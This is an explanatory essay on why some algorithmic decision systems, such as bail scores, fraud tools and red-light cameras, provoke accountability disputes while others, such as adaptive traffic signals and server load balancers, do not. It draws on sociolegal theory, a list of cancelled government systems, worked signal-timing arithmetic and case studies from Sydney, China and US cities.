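# Why some algorithmic decision systems escaped accountability disputes while others did not

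## What counts as an accountability dispute, and which systems have had one

Public bodies and companies have used software to make decisions about people for decades, and most of it attracts little attention. A traffic signal controller, the roadside computer that times the green lights at a junction, uses a formula that keeps thousands of people waiting every day. A bail score also comes from a formula, which uses facts such as a defendant's age and past arrests to estimate how likely that person is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. People rarely go to court over signal timing, but lawyers, legislators and reporters have argued over risk scores like these for years.

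The contrast is only partly true. Drivers and residents have sometimes fought over traffic signals, and some fraud-detection software has caused national scandals while other fraud-detection software goes undiscussed. The stakes of a single decision matter, but they don't fully explain which systems are disputed either. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, expects that much routine, low-stakes use of algorithms will cause little concern even when it malfunctions. That doesn't explain why some systems with modest stakes provoke protests, or why some with large stakes ran for years before anyone objected.

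### Accountability and disputes about it

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which is close to good conduct. The forum can be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The consequences can be informal, such as having to answer in front of television cameras. Similarly, an ombudsman who cannot fine an agency can still expose it to pressure from a parliament.

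Publishing information does not by itself meet this definition. A city could post its signal timings online and still answer to nobody, because no particular forum would have to examine them. Consulting residents beforehand does not meet it either, since Bovens treats accountability as happening after the fact.

Busuioc applies the definition to algorithms and insists that the actor is always human: the company that supplies a model, the agency that buys it, or the official who acts on its output. Officials sometimes blame the algorithm instead. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, describe how Stanford Medical Center's plan for distributing Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers. Staff said a "very complex algorithm" had not worked properly, but it had applied the rules that the hospital's own decision-makers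 had chosen.

An accountability dispute is a public conflict in which people demand that someone explain, justify, correct or stop an automated system's decisions. Disputes often start because part of Bovens's accountability relationship is missing, and people want an explanation that nobody had felt obliged to give. But the people who run a system can also be held accountable without any dispute. A road authority, for example, may report to a council committee every year, take hostile questions about congestion and lose money over its answers without any newspaper mentioning its signal software.

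### Legitimacy, and what silence can mean

Whether people object also depends on whether they think the decision-maker has the right to decide. The most cited definition of legitimacy, from Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), is a general perception or assumption that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of some society. Suchman distinguishes legitimacy based on self-interest, on moral approval, and on being taken for granted. *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* (Tyler, 2006) defines legitimacy as a property that leads people to believe an authority is appropriate, proper and just, so that they defer to its decisions voluntarily. Both definitions concern perceived legitimacy, so an agency can have a lot of it and still make bad decisions.

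Because Suchman's definition includes the word "assumption", it covers quiet systems that nobody has ever thought about. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, distinguish four states. An organisation is "accepted" when people take it for granted, "proper" when someone has recently examined it and approved, "debated" when there is active disagreement, and "illegitimate" when society thinks it should change radically or close. For example, shoppers accept a long-established food company without reflection, while the state inspects it and judges it proper. Deephouse and colleagues regard legitimacy based on inspection as less secure, since an evaluator who is still looking may yet find a problem. On this view, a signal controller that nobody has examined may have more secure legitimacy with the public than a bail tool that has passed three audits.

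It is hard to know from the outside which state a silent public is in. In *The Work of Legitimacy*, Eyal and Fu (2025) draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who noted that people may obey out of self-interest, or out of weakness because they see no acceptable alternative. They also find Tyler's account circular because it explains legitimacy by a belief in fairness, which is very nearly the belief that needs explaining. They propose studying the work that officials do to keep commands defensible, instead of studying belief. Even without going that far, one can accept that compliance is weak evidence of approval and that silence is weaker evidence still.

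People may send no letters, file no lawsuits and hold no marches for at least three reasons. They may accept the system, knowing that it makes decisions and thinking this proper. They may be indifferent, meaning that they know about it, or could easily find out, but don't care enough to form a view. Or they may be ignorant that a decision took place. If somebody publishes the facts, acceptance should survive, and indifference usually will unless the stakes turn out larger than people had supposed, but ignorance can turn into anger within days. Weber's helpless subject differs from all three because such a person already knows and disapproves. New information would not end that person's silence, but a new place to complain might.

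### Legibility, contestability and value-ladenness

Three features of a decision task recur in explanations of why some systems draw complaints.

Legibility is how far an outsider can see that a decision was made, by what rule, and with what effect on whom. A system can be illegible even to the body that runs it. Los Angeles County piloted a risk score for child welfare cases but decided not to go ahead with it because the county could not see how the variables affected families' scores. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a Data Justice Lab study of cancelled government systems, describes the case.

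Contestability is how far a decision subject, the person affected by an automated decision, can challenge the decision and get it reversed or repaired. In Massachusetts, a special commission on bail reform noted that defendants would find it difficult to challenge the results of a proprietary risk tool. Redden and colleagues count this among the reasons the state's Senate did not introduce one.

Value-ladenness is how far a task requires choosing between interests or ideals that people disagree about. Levy and colleagues give the example of the Silicon Valley Triage Tool in Santa Clara County, California. It combines data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will cost public services the most in the coming year, and the county uses the prediction to decide who gets priority for permanent housing. Somebody had to choose future cost as the thing to predict, although the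 tool's creators called it fair and objective. Predicting cost may push young people down the list because they cost little now, even though they may suffer for longer. It may do the same to women, immigrants and minorities if they cost less for reasons unrelated to need. Choosing cost may be defensible, because high cost often goes with high need and savings can pay for other people's housing, but a more accurate forecast would not settle whether it is.

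Each of these features can make a dispute more or less likely. People cannot complain about a decision they cannot see, so low legibility should reduce complaints, but secrecy is also a common grievance once a system becomes known. Having no way to appeal a decision may discourage people from complaining, or it may leave them with no outlet except the press. Which effect occurs depends on how far a complaint has already gone.

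### From injury to claim, and from claim to forum

The usual account of that journey comes from the sociology of law. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) start from the observation that courts see only a tiny fraction of the events that could have become disputes, and ask what happens to the rest. Their running example is a shipyard worker who has installed asbestos insulation for ten years. For a long time, men in that trade took it for granted that they would end up with trouble breathing. At this stage the worker has an injury but does not perceive it as one. Felstiner and colleagues call it naming when the worker recognises the injury. Blaming follows when the worker holds the employer or the manufacturer responsible and believes that something could be done about it. Claiming means asking that party for a remedy. There is a dispute only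 if the other side rejects the claim, in whole or in part, and a delay that feels like resistance counts as a rejection.

Most potential disputes end early because people do not see an experience as an injury, blame nobody for it, or complain to a spouse instead of the company. Felstiner and colleagues distinguish a grievance from a complaint "against no one in particular", such as one about the weather or inflation. They also cite research on how people assign causes, which found that people who blame themselves are less likely to perceive an injury and, if they do, less likely to voice it.

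The example of a driver held at a red light for an extra forty seconds shows how a complaint can end partway along this path. The driver may notice the wait, but every junction has waits, and nothing on the road shows how long the light would have stayed red under a different setting. A driver who does feel wronged is likely to blame the other traffic, which leaves no one to answer the complaint. Even a driver who suspects the timing plan would have to find out which office set it, and would be seeking redress for a delay of only forty seconds.

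A defendant whom a judge detains after seeing a high risk score is in a very different position. The defendant readily recognizes detention as an injury, faces a prosecutor, and has a lawyer whose job is to look for someone or something to blame. The lawyer can blame the score, provided that they learn of it and can find out what went into it. A claim can also be resolved without a dispute. If a bank releases a wrongly blocked payment after one telephone call, the customer has suffered an injury, identified who caused it and made a claim, but there is no dispute because the bank did not reject the claim.

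For a conflict to become public in the sense used here, the people with the claim must then find a forum that will hear it. Felstiner and colleagues treat this as a choice of mechanism and stress its importance, because courts, agencies and mediators each have their own rules of relevance, costs, delays and remedies. Lawyers act as gatekeepers, and in consumer cases they often persuade clients that a grievance is not worth pursuing. Kritzer, who builds on the same framework, describes a lawsuit as developing through a series of stages and barriers.

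A forum can also influence the earlier steps of a dispute. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme on which a woman told how she had won damages from the police after a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. They already knew what had happened to them, but her public victory turned their shame into outrage. Disputes over software can spread in the same way. A commentary from the Hertie School, a university in Berlin, discusses protests in 2020 against the algorithm that set British pupils' exam grades and against an automated debt programme in Australia. It argues that people contested these systems successfully only once a large audience could see the faulty results and the harm they caused. Governments ran both systems, which also made it easier to find a party to blame.

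### Sixty-one cancelled systems

The Data Justice Lab made the best-known attempt to list automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled. Between February and September 2020, Redden and colleagues asked researchers and civil society organisations in several countries for examples. They also ran keyword searches of press reports, government documents and organisations' websites. They covered Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, partly because they could read the languages. They found 61 systems, 33 of them in North America, and wrote longer case studies of twelve, drawing on documents and interviews with 23 people.

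Policing and law account for 32 of the 61 cases. Fraud detection and related work in welfare and benefits accounts for 12, child protection for five, education for four, immigration for three and finance for two. Border control, health and "smart city" projects have one each, and there is no heading for traffic control. These counts support the contrast between disputed and quiet systems less strongly than they appear to, because more than half of the policing and law cases involve facial recognition. Sixteen are government agencies that gave it up, and another is Clearview AI's decision to stop selling it in Canada. Without them, policing and law has 15 cases, not far above welfare.

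The stage at which governments acted also matters. They stopped 31 of the systems after putting them to use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The remaining 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, in places where the police may never have used it. Such a ban is a public conflict over automated decisions, but it does not show that a system failed.

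Redden and colleagues then coded the reasons for each cancellation. One system could have several, and the 61 systems have 147 between them.

| Factor in the decision to pause or cancel | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Protest or criticism from civil society groups | 26 |
| Investigative or critical press coverage | 24 |
| Legal action, including city bans | 19 |
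| Official worries about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a public body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

The most common reason for ending a system was that officials doubted it worked, which does not fit well with the idea that public anger brings an end to bad algorithms. The figure for legal action is also weaker evidence for that idea than it looks, because nine of the 19 cases are city councils passing ordinances against facial recognition or predictive policing. The other ten involved a legal challenge. Eight of those succeeded, one was still pending, and in one the government dropped the system before a judge could rule. Protest and press coverage each appear in around two fifths of cases overall. Among the 31 systems already in use, 17 had drawn investigative or critical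 coverage, and 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge. Doubts about effectiveness can also be hard to separate from outside pressure, since an official under attack may find it easier to say that a tool does not work than that the critics were right. Redden and colleagues warn that desk research often cannot establish whether press coverage caused a decision.

Systems can also be cancelled without a dispute. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tried a predictive policing system called PRECOBS for four years, commissioned an independent review and decided against it. In Victoria, Australia, administrators abandoned an American health record system because it did not meet local requirements. In 35 of the 61 cases, the researchers recorded no civil society critique. Disputes can continue for years before a system is cancelled, if it is cancelled at all. Australia's debt programme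 ran for nearly four years through reviews, lawsuits and hostile coverage.

### Why the list cannot measure quiet failure

The study suits its purpose of learning from known cancellations. It cannot show how often systems fail in one area compared with another, and Redden and colleagues say that it is difficult to identify patterns with certainty without public registers of the systems in use. A case was included only if an expert had heard of the system or a reporter or agency had written about it, so someone had to notice the original injury and others had to learn of it first. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, made the same point about surveys of grievances, writing that injuries nobody perceives "have no hope of being recorded".

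A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose two areas of government each run 1,000 automated systems, and 50 in each area do serious harm. In the first area, every harmed person gets a letter with the agency's name on it, and the press reports the cancellation of 20 of the 50 harmful systems. In the second, the harm consists of small delays spread over a whole city, and the press reports only one cancellation. A list of reported cancellations would then show 20 cases against one, although the two areas fail equally often. If the second area failed three times as often, it would still have only about three cases on the list and would look much safer than the first.

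Redden and colleagues have direct evidence that some systems went undisputed because few people knew about them. In many of their cases, press coverage revealed a little-known trial or working system, and in some of these the authorities then stepped in to pause it. Before the coverage, an observer would have classed such a system as undisputed. The list also covers only government systems, so card payment screening, load balancing between commercial servers and most content moderation could not have appeared on it, however badly they had gone.

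Later collections repair some of this. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) studies abandonment, which it defines as a decision from above to stop developing or using a harmful system, usually after calls from below. The accompanying *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database* lists 40 cases and records whether each system's owner had abandoned it by December 2023, so readers can compare systems that survived criticism with systems that did not. *The Fall of an Algorithm* links the outcome to factors including public awareness of the algorithm, the visibility of criticism and the regulatory environment. The first two come close to legibility as defined above. But every case entered the collection because somebody had criticised the system, so the study can show what helps a complaint succeed but not why a complaint never arises.

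More recently, *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) used the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, with contributions from volunteers. The study selected every case whose recorded response included one of thirteen terms, such as "scrapped", "halted" or "withdrawal", then excluded those in which the owner had only updated the system or later brought it back. Because these incidents mostly concern systems already in use, the study also surveyed AI practitioners to find projects that ended before launch. The survey can find abandonments that no newspaper reported, which the Data Justice Lab could find only by luck. The study still misses systems that work badly but stay in service, since they haven't been abandoned and their faults may have gone unnoticed.

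All these collections lack a denominator, the number of systems in use whether or not anyone has complained. Governments have begun to supply one. OECD's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) maps 83 repositories of public algorithms around the world, and Canada's first federal AI register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems. Even a complete register would give only the number of systems. A failure rate also requires someone to measure errors in systems nobody has complained about, and there is little pressure to pay for that work.

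Comparing closely related systems avoids part of the difficulty. Traffic signals and enforcement cameras at the same junction often have the same road authority, and they always have the same drivers and local newspaper. If people dispute the cameras but not the signals, the factors the two systems share cannot explain the difference.

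## Adaptive traffic signals, and the cameras at the same junctions

Many traffic signals run on a fixed plan, a list of green and red times that engineers work out in advance from average traffic. Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981) pointed out in *SCOOT* that counting traffic costs money, so in many towns the figures behind the plan were months or years out of date. Adaptive signals use sensors in the road to change the times continuously.

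Two systems dominate adaptive traffic signal control. A British government laboratory began work on SCOOT (Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique) in 1973, and the road department of New South Wales developed SCATS (Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System) in the same decade. SCATS is used at more than 60,000 intersections in 200 cities, according to Transport for NSW's *Move Smarter*, and SCOOT is used in more than 350 cities, according to *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026).

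### How the timings change

Both systems normally rely on inductive loops, coils of wire under the road surface that detect vehicles above them. SCOOT's loops lie well back from the stop line, ideally just after the previous junction, so that the computer can predict when a group of cars will arrive and how long the queue will be. SCATS's loops lie at the stop line and measure how much of the green time vehicles use.

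That share is the degree of saturation:

DS = (g − W) / g

Here g is the green time in seconds and W is the wasted green. W is the time the loop was empty during the green, minus one normal gap for each vehicle that crossed, because cars leave gaps even in dense traffic. SCOOT calculates saturation from traffic flow instead, but the idea is the same.

The software then adjusts three settings. One is the green split, the division of green time between competing movements. A few seconds before each change of lights, SCOOT compares changing early, on time or late, and picks whichever leaves the busiest approach least saturated. Each decision moves the change by a few seconds at most. Hunt and colleagues calculate that SCOOT makes about 6,000 of these decisions an hour in a network of 50 junctions. In their experience, two thirds left the timing unchanged.

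The cycle length is the time a junction takes to give every stream of traffic a green light. The junction loses some time whenever one stream stops and another starts, so longer cycles let more vehicles through. If each cycle loses 10 seconds, a 60-second cycle loses ten minutes in every hour and a 120-second cycle loses five. SCOOT lengthens the cycle when the busiest junction in an area is more than about 90 per cent saturated and shortens it when there is spare capacity. Longer cycles also mean longer red lights, so engineers cap the cycle length, typically at between 90 and 120 seconds.

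The offset is the delay between the start of green at one junction and at the next. If the junctions are 400 metres apart, cars travelling at 40 km/h take 36 seconds to get from one to the other, so a 36-second offset lets them pass both without stopping.

Hunt and colleagues surveyed traffic at 62 signals in Glasgow and Coventry and found that SCOOT cut vehicle delay by about 12 per cent on average compared with good, recent fixed-time signal plans.

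### One cycle in numbers

Suppose a junction has a 120-second cycle, with 80 seconds of green for the main road and 40 for the side road. For simplicity, there is no yellow light, and each car covers the detector loop for one second, followed by a normal one-second gap.

During the main road's green, 38 cars cross and the loop is empty for 42 seconds. Normal gaps between cars account for 38 of those seconds, so W is 4 seconds and DS is (80 − 4)/80 = 0.95. During the side road's green, 14 cars cross and the loop is empty for 26 seconds. Normal gaps account for 14 of those, so W is 12 seconds and DS is (40 − 12)/40 = 0.70.

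The exact code is a trade secret, but Riehl and colleagues rebuilt the next step from published studies. In their version, the busier movement gains green time equal to the difference in saturation multiplied by a tuning factor. With a factor of 20 seconds, the main road gains 0.25 × 20 = 5 seconds and the side road loses 5. If traffic is the same in the next cycle, the main road's saturation falls to 76/85, or 0.89, and the side road's rises to 28/35, or 0.80. Their version lengthens the cycle only above 0.925 and shortens it only below 0.875, so the main road's 0.89 keeps the cycle at 120 seconds.

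A driver who reaches the side road just as the light turns red now waits 85 seconds instead of 80, because the main road gets five more seconds of green.

### Whose delay counts

An objective function is the quantity a system is built to make as large or as small as possible. SCOOT's is a performance index based on the average vehicle queues across the area, which would be zero if every vehicle met a green light. Engineers can add other terms, such as the number of stops. The basic index gives a full bus the same weight as a car carrying one person. The lights must leave pedestrians enough time to cross, but the index does not include the time they spend waiting.

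Even an index that included everyone would require a choice about how to weigh their delays, which better traffic data would not settle. Suppose a new timing plan saves 1,000 drivers 10 seconds each and delays 50 pedestrians by 60 seconds each. The drivers gain 10,000 seconds and the pedestrians lose 3,000, so total delay falls by 7,000 seconds. Someone who thinks a pedestrian's second should count for four of a driver's would reject the plan, and so might someone who cares most about the longest wait.

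The problem is worse if the sensors detect only vehicles. A plan that saved each of those drivers one second would then appear to cut delay by 1,000 seconds, even though the pedestrians would lose 3,000 seconds and total delay would rise by 2,000.

Road authorities have made these choices in writing. Roads and Maritime Services' *Traffic Signals in Microsimulation Modelling* (2018), since superseded, was guidance for people who simulate junctions in New South Wales. Its default aim was to minimise total delay while keeping delays for minor movements "in a reasonable range" compared with those for major movements. It recommended coordinating signals to favour the major flows and giving pedestrians at least six seconds of green, or more where safety required it. Green time that other movements did not use went to the main one.

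The transport researcher David Levinson argues in The Conversation that governments left signal timing to engineers because it involves mathematics, but that it also involves priorities and so belongs to public policy. Mirjalili (2026), in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, gives the example of a junction by a school at half past eight, where queuing cars, a bus full of children, pupils on foot and a cyclist all compete for the same seconds of signal time. Signal timing is clearly value-laden by the definition in the previous section, so there must be another reason why it has caused so few disputes.

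### Main roads and side roads in Esslingen

Riehl and colleagues at ETH Zürich measured how unevenly signals can distribute delay among drivers. They simulated five junctions on Schorndorfer Strasse, a busy road in the German city of Esslingen am Neckar, using traffic from an afternoon peak in March 2024. They ran each control method 20 times. The methods included a fixed plan, a combined imitation of SCOOT and SCATS, and Max-Pressure, which responds to current queues.

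They also tested two changes to the imitation of SCOOT and SCATS. The first uses an exponentially growing penalty to hold back extra green time for the busy road when vehicles on the other roads have accumulated a lot of waiting time. The second helps a driver who has just missed a green by ending the other road's green slightly early and giving that time back in the next cycle.

The Gini coefficient in the results measures how unequal the delays are, with 0 meaning every vehicle loses the same amount of time. The last two columns give median delays for vehicles that started on the main road and on side roads.

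| Method of control | Gini of delays | Longest delay (s) | Average delay (s) | Main road (s) | Side roads (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOOT/SCATS imitation | 0.509 | 878 | 127 | 115 | 138 |
| With waiting-time penalty | 0.499 | 852 | 114 | 98 | 129 |
| With early end to green | 0.496 | 808 | 129 | 115 | 140 |
| Max-Pressure | 0.577 | 1,247 | 145 | 133 | 164 |
| Fixed plan | 0.641 | 2,677 | 325 | 318 | 338 |

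The ordinary adaptive system was much more equal than the fixed plan, although nobody designed it for equality. Riehl and colleagues attribute this to the saturation formula, which divides by green time, so a road that already has plenty of green time has a low saturation and gets no more.

Side-road drivers still lost more time than main-road drivers under every method. Under the imitation of SCOOT and SCATS, their median delay was 22 seconds longer. Riehl and colleagues say the waiting-time penalty reduced this disadvantage, but their figures are mixed. Both groups' median delays fell, but the main road's fell further, so the gap grew to 31 seconds. In a separate comparison of averages, the gap shrank from about six seconds to under two, but both groups' averages were above 140 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the overall average of 114. The gains in equality were also small, and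 the longest delay varied greatly between runs. The study measured only vehicles, so it doesn't show how the methods affected pedestrians.

Unfairness between drivers could in principle cause disputes. Riehl, Künstler and colleagues (2026), in *Distributive Perimetral Queue Balancing Mechanisms*, warn of political resistance to traffic control that people perceive as unfair. In their simulation of San Francisco's Financial District, signals that held cars at the edge of crowded zones raised average flow by about 13 per cent but lengthened the average queue at the junctions by 5.7 per cent. Sharing the green time according to queue length then shortened those queues by about 8 per cent. The warning is still a prediction, because only Zürich has tried this kind of control on real streets, and only in a preliminary version.

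### Sydney's pedestrians

Adaptive signals did draw objections in Sydney, mainly from pedestrians. In *Some problems with Sydney traffic signals*, a campaigner for the walking group WalkSydney complains that the loops count vehicles while nothing counts the hundreds or thousands of people who may be crossing. According to Levinson, a detected car can extend its own green, but a pedestrian has to press a button, and someone who presses it a second too late waits for the whole cycle. The crossing time is also no longer when a hundred people are waiting than when one is.

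The state transport agency had already tested a remedy. On 7 January 2018 it cut the maximum signal cycle in the core of the city centre from 110 seconds to 90. According to Better Streets' *Green Lights More Often*, the agency monitored the change for three months and found that pedestrian waits fell by at least 18 per cent at every measured site and by up to 40 per cent on some streets. Buses ran as fast as before or faster on most streets.

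Simple arithmetic predicts a fall of about this size. If pedestrians arrive at random, their average wait is (C − g)²/2C, where C is the length of the signal cycle and g is the length of the walk signal, both in seconds. With a six-second walk signal, shortening the cycle from 110 seconds to 90 cuts the average wait from 49 seconds to 39, or by about 20 per cent.

The reports were not public until Jake Coppinger, a member of the campaign group Better Streets, obtained them through an information request in 2025. Better Streets chose which findings to highlight, but the agency did the monitoring. The agency has not extended the shorter cycle to the rest of the inner city, although the lord mayor asked it to years earlier. Similarly, it introduced automatic walk signals in the city centre and some inner areas during the Covid-19 pandemic but did not make them state-wide, because this "would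 unnecessarily impact on traffic flow", according to the encyclopedia article *Traffic signal operation in New South Wales*.

In April 2025 WalkSydney, Coppinger and Sara Stace of Better Streets asked Transport for NSW for the timing data from signals across the state. The agency refused in May, met the campaigners in July, and refused again in August after they narrowed the request to a single weekday. WalkSydney's *Why won’t Transport for NSW share SCATS Traffic Signal Phasing Data?* reproduces the correspondence. Western Australia publishes the same kind of data from the same system. WalkSydney now asks volunteers to time signals for the Better Intersections project.

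This is an accountability dispute, but it has stayed small. It began with people willing to study design manuals and file information requests.

The government has since begun to count pedestrians in a few places. At a junction near Manly's ferry wharf, where a crowd can grow from a dozen people to more than a thousand within minutes, thermal cameras now feed pedestrian numbers into SCATS, which responds to surges with longer or more frequent walk signals. NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* reports a 34 per cent drop in people stepping out on the flashing red signal. It also reports plans for a second site in Parramatta in 2026. The result comes from one unusual junction and concerns risky crossings, not injuries. The cameras address the complaint that the system could not detect pedestrians, but the agency still has to decide how much pedestrians' time should count against drivers'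 time.

### AI-run signals in Beijing and Shanghai

Chinese cities are going further by using newer AI systems to control the lights. China's state news agency reported in July that AI agents help to run more than 1,200 junctions in Shanghai (新华社, *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵*, 2026). These systems pursue a goal over many steps without approval of each one. According to the report, average speeds rose by 4.1 per cent at the junctions, 14.3 per cent on 15 priority stretches of road and 12 per cent in five core areas. The agency began by telling readers that they may not know AI is easing their commute.

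Police officers in Shanghai used to spend the morning peak adjusting lights by hand at the worst bottlenecks, where waiting drivers could see them. Xinhua reports that many now spend that time on street enforcement, stopping pedestrians who cross in the wrong place and riders without helmets.

In Beijing's Haidian district, AI runs the signals at 19 junctions. The software can produce about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and lengthen a green light by up to 15 seconds, the city newspaper 北京日报 reported in June in *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). Speeds rose by about 21 per cent at 13 of the junctions. 人民日报's *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明* (2026) reports that drivers elsewhere in the city have also noticed green lights arriving sooner and several in a row.

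These accounts come from state and party media, which have little reason to look for people who lost time, and the published gains are for vehicles.

In November, 人民網's *北京のクラウド制御型信号機、最適な信号時間をスマートに算出* (2026) described a driver in Beijing whose phone announced that the green light had been extended by 10 seconds and that the car should get through. Road users can almost never compare the light they met with the one they would otherwise have met. This driver could, and had gained from the change. If drivers on the crossing road heard that their red had grown by 10 seconds, some might start to ask why.

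Without that comparison, most complaints about signals stop at naming, the first step in turning an injury into a claim. Sydney's campaigners got further only by timing lights themselves and obtaining a before-and-after study.

### Cameras that send fines

The Beijing software also enforces traffic law. According to 北京日报, it can follow a car that makes an illegal U-turn from camera to camera until one captures the number plate. The same cameras thus help to lengthen green lights and to penalise drivers, who are more likely to notice a penalty than a longer green.

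Red-light cameras in the United States work more simply. A sensor registers a vehicle entering the junction after the light has turned red, and a camera photographs its plate. The city mails a fine to the registered owner, in a letter that gives the time, place, amount and a way to contest the fine, usually with the photographs. The owner knows at once what happened and whom to blame, and can take a dispute to an existing forum.

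The size of the loss does not explain why cameras cause far more disputes than adaptive signals. Suppose a signal plan delays a commuter by five seconds at each of ten junctions, twice a day, for 230 working days. That adds up to 6.4 hours a year. If the commuter values an hour at $20, the loss is $128, more than Chicago's $100 fine for running a red light.

American drivers have fought the cameras in court, in referendums and in state legislatures. In *Tupper v. City of St. Louis* (2015), Missouri's Supreme Court struck down the city's red-light camera ordinance because it presumed that the owner had been driving unless the owner proved otherwise. St. Louis passed a new camera law in 2024, designed to identify the driver. Houston's voters rejected cameras in a 2010 referendum, and the city later paid its contractor $4.8 million to settle the dispute over ending the contract. Texas banned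 red-light cameras in 2019, though it let some cities finish existing contracts. Ohio instead passed a law that reduces a city's state funding by the amount the city collects in camera fines, and the state's Supreme Court upheld that law in 2022.

Some disputes began with an obvious error. In 2012 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that a speed camera had produced a ticket for a car going 38 miles per hour, when the city's own images showed the car stopped at a red light. Baltimore shut its cameras down in 2013, and the newspaper later revealed an audit that had found errors in more than a tenth of tickets. The city restarted the programme in 2017. A faulty signal detector could mismeasure a queue for months without giving any driver similar evidence.

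Camera fines are also recorded with addresses, so outsiders can count them by neighborhood, but nobody keeps a comparable record of who waits at red lights. ProPublica reported in 2022 that households in Chicago's majority Black and Hispanic ZIP codes had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas.

Some places are still introducing cameras despite their defeat elsewhere. California authorised speed-camera trials in six cities in 2023, and San Francisco switched on the first in 2025. The law seems designed to address several of the usual objections, since tickets carry no licence points and poorer owners pay less.

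Cameras and signals differ in more than visibility. A driver who gets a camera ticket is accused of breaking the law and has to pay a fine, and a private contractor may profit from it. In Chicago, a former city official went to prison for taking bribes from the camera company. People also object to cameras for these reasons, so comparing the two systems cannot isolate the effect of being able to see the decision.

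The length of a yellow light is part of signal timing but also determines who gets a ticket, so it allows a closer comparison. In 2014 Chicago's inspector general found that the city had issued about 77,000 tickets, worth some $7.7 million, at lights where the yellow was about a tenth of a second short of the three-second minimum. An adaptive signal can move five seconds from one road to another, a far larger change, without anyone objecting.

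Mats Järlström, who lived in Oregon, had no reason to examine the standard formula for timing yellow lights, which had been in use for decades, until his wife received a red-light camera ticket in 2013. He studied the formula and concluded that it gave turning drivers too little time, because they slow down before they turn. The state's engineering board fined him $500 for practising engineering without a licence. He sued, and in 2018 a federal judge ruled that the state had violated his right to free speech. Two years later the Institute of Transportation Engineers, the profession's international association, adopted a version of his correction.

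## Load balancing in computer networks, power grids and schools

A traffic signal makes some drivers wait longer to reduce total delay, and computer networks share out work in a similar way. A busy website runs on many servers, and a program called a load balancer decides which one answers each request for a page. These decisions have caused almost no public conflict. Internet providers, electricity companies and school districts also spread a load over limited capacity, but some of them have had bitter disputes about it.

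### How a load balancer picks a server

The simplest rule is round robin, in which the load balancer sends requests to the servers in turn. It needs no information about the servers, but it can keep sending work to one that is stuck on several slow requests. The least-connections rule avoids this by choosing the server with the fewest requests in progress, but the load balancer then needs a current count for every server. If several load balancers rely on counts that are a second old, they may all pick the same idle server and overload it.

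Another rule is to pick two servers at random and send the request to the less busy one. Suppose servers A, B, C and D have 6, 2, 9 and 3 requests in progress. The six possible pairs are equally likely. B is the less busy server in three of them, D in two and A in one. C, the busiest, never gets the request, even though the load balancer compares only two counts.

Computer scientists study this rule by imagining n requests arriving one by one at n servers. If each request goes to a random server, the fullest server ends up with about ln n / ln ln n requests, where ln is the natural logarithm. If each goes to the less full of two random servers, the fullest ends up with about ln ln n / ln 2, as Mitzenmacher, Richa and Sitaraman explain in *The Power of Two Random Choices*. For a billion servers, the formulas give roughly 7 and 4. They leave out smaller terms, which matter more with a single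 choice. *The power of two choices* (Har-Peled, 2024) puts the fullest server at 13 requests with one choice and 4 with two, for the same number of servers.

The second choice helps so much because a request can join a crowded server only if both sampled servers are crowded. Suppose one server in ten holds two or more requests. The chance of sampling two such servers is one in a hundred, so at most about one server in a hundred will end up with three. By the same reasoning, at most about one in 10,000 will end up with four, and one in 100 million with five. A third choice adds little. It changes the divisor in the formula from ln 2 to ln 3, which *What if we tried Less Power?* (2023) calls a small difference compared with the gap between one choice and two.

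### Why website users don't object

Someone who opens a weather page gets the same page from any server. A request may take a few hundredths of a second longer, but the next one will probably go to a different server, so the same person is not repeatedly delayed. On roads, by contrast, the people on a side street can be worse off every day.

When load balancing goes wrong, the company that runs the servers bears much of the cost, because it loses sales while the site is slow or down and has to pay engineers to fix the problem. Users who complain about an outage want the site back and rarely care which server was overloaded. They also have little reason to disagree about the goal, since shortening the longest queue helps nearly everyone.

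Users can't see this happening, but secrecy doesn't explain why they don't object. Textbooks print the rules, and a website that announced its own would probably get no complaints. Users are indifferent in the sense used earlier, and they should remain so even when the rules are public, as long as the requests are interchangeable.

### Comcast and BitTorrent

In 2007 Comcast was the second-largest broadband provider in the United States. It said it had to manage congestion on its network, and did so by interfering with one kind of use, peer-to-peer file sharing. BitTorrent, the best-known example, lets people download pieces of a large file from each other's computers instead of from a central server. Some users shared pirated films, but broadcasters such as CBS also used it to distribute video legally.

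When two computers exchange data over the internet, either can end the connection by sending a reset packet, a short message signaling a serious error. Comcast's equipment sent each computer a reset packet forged to look as if it came from the other. The customer's upload stopped, and nothing showed that Comcast had stopped it.

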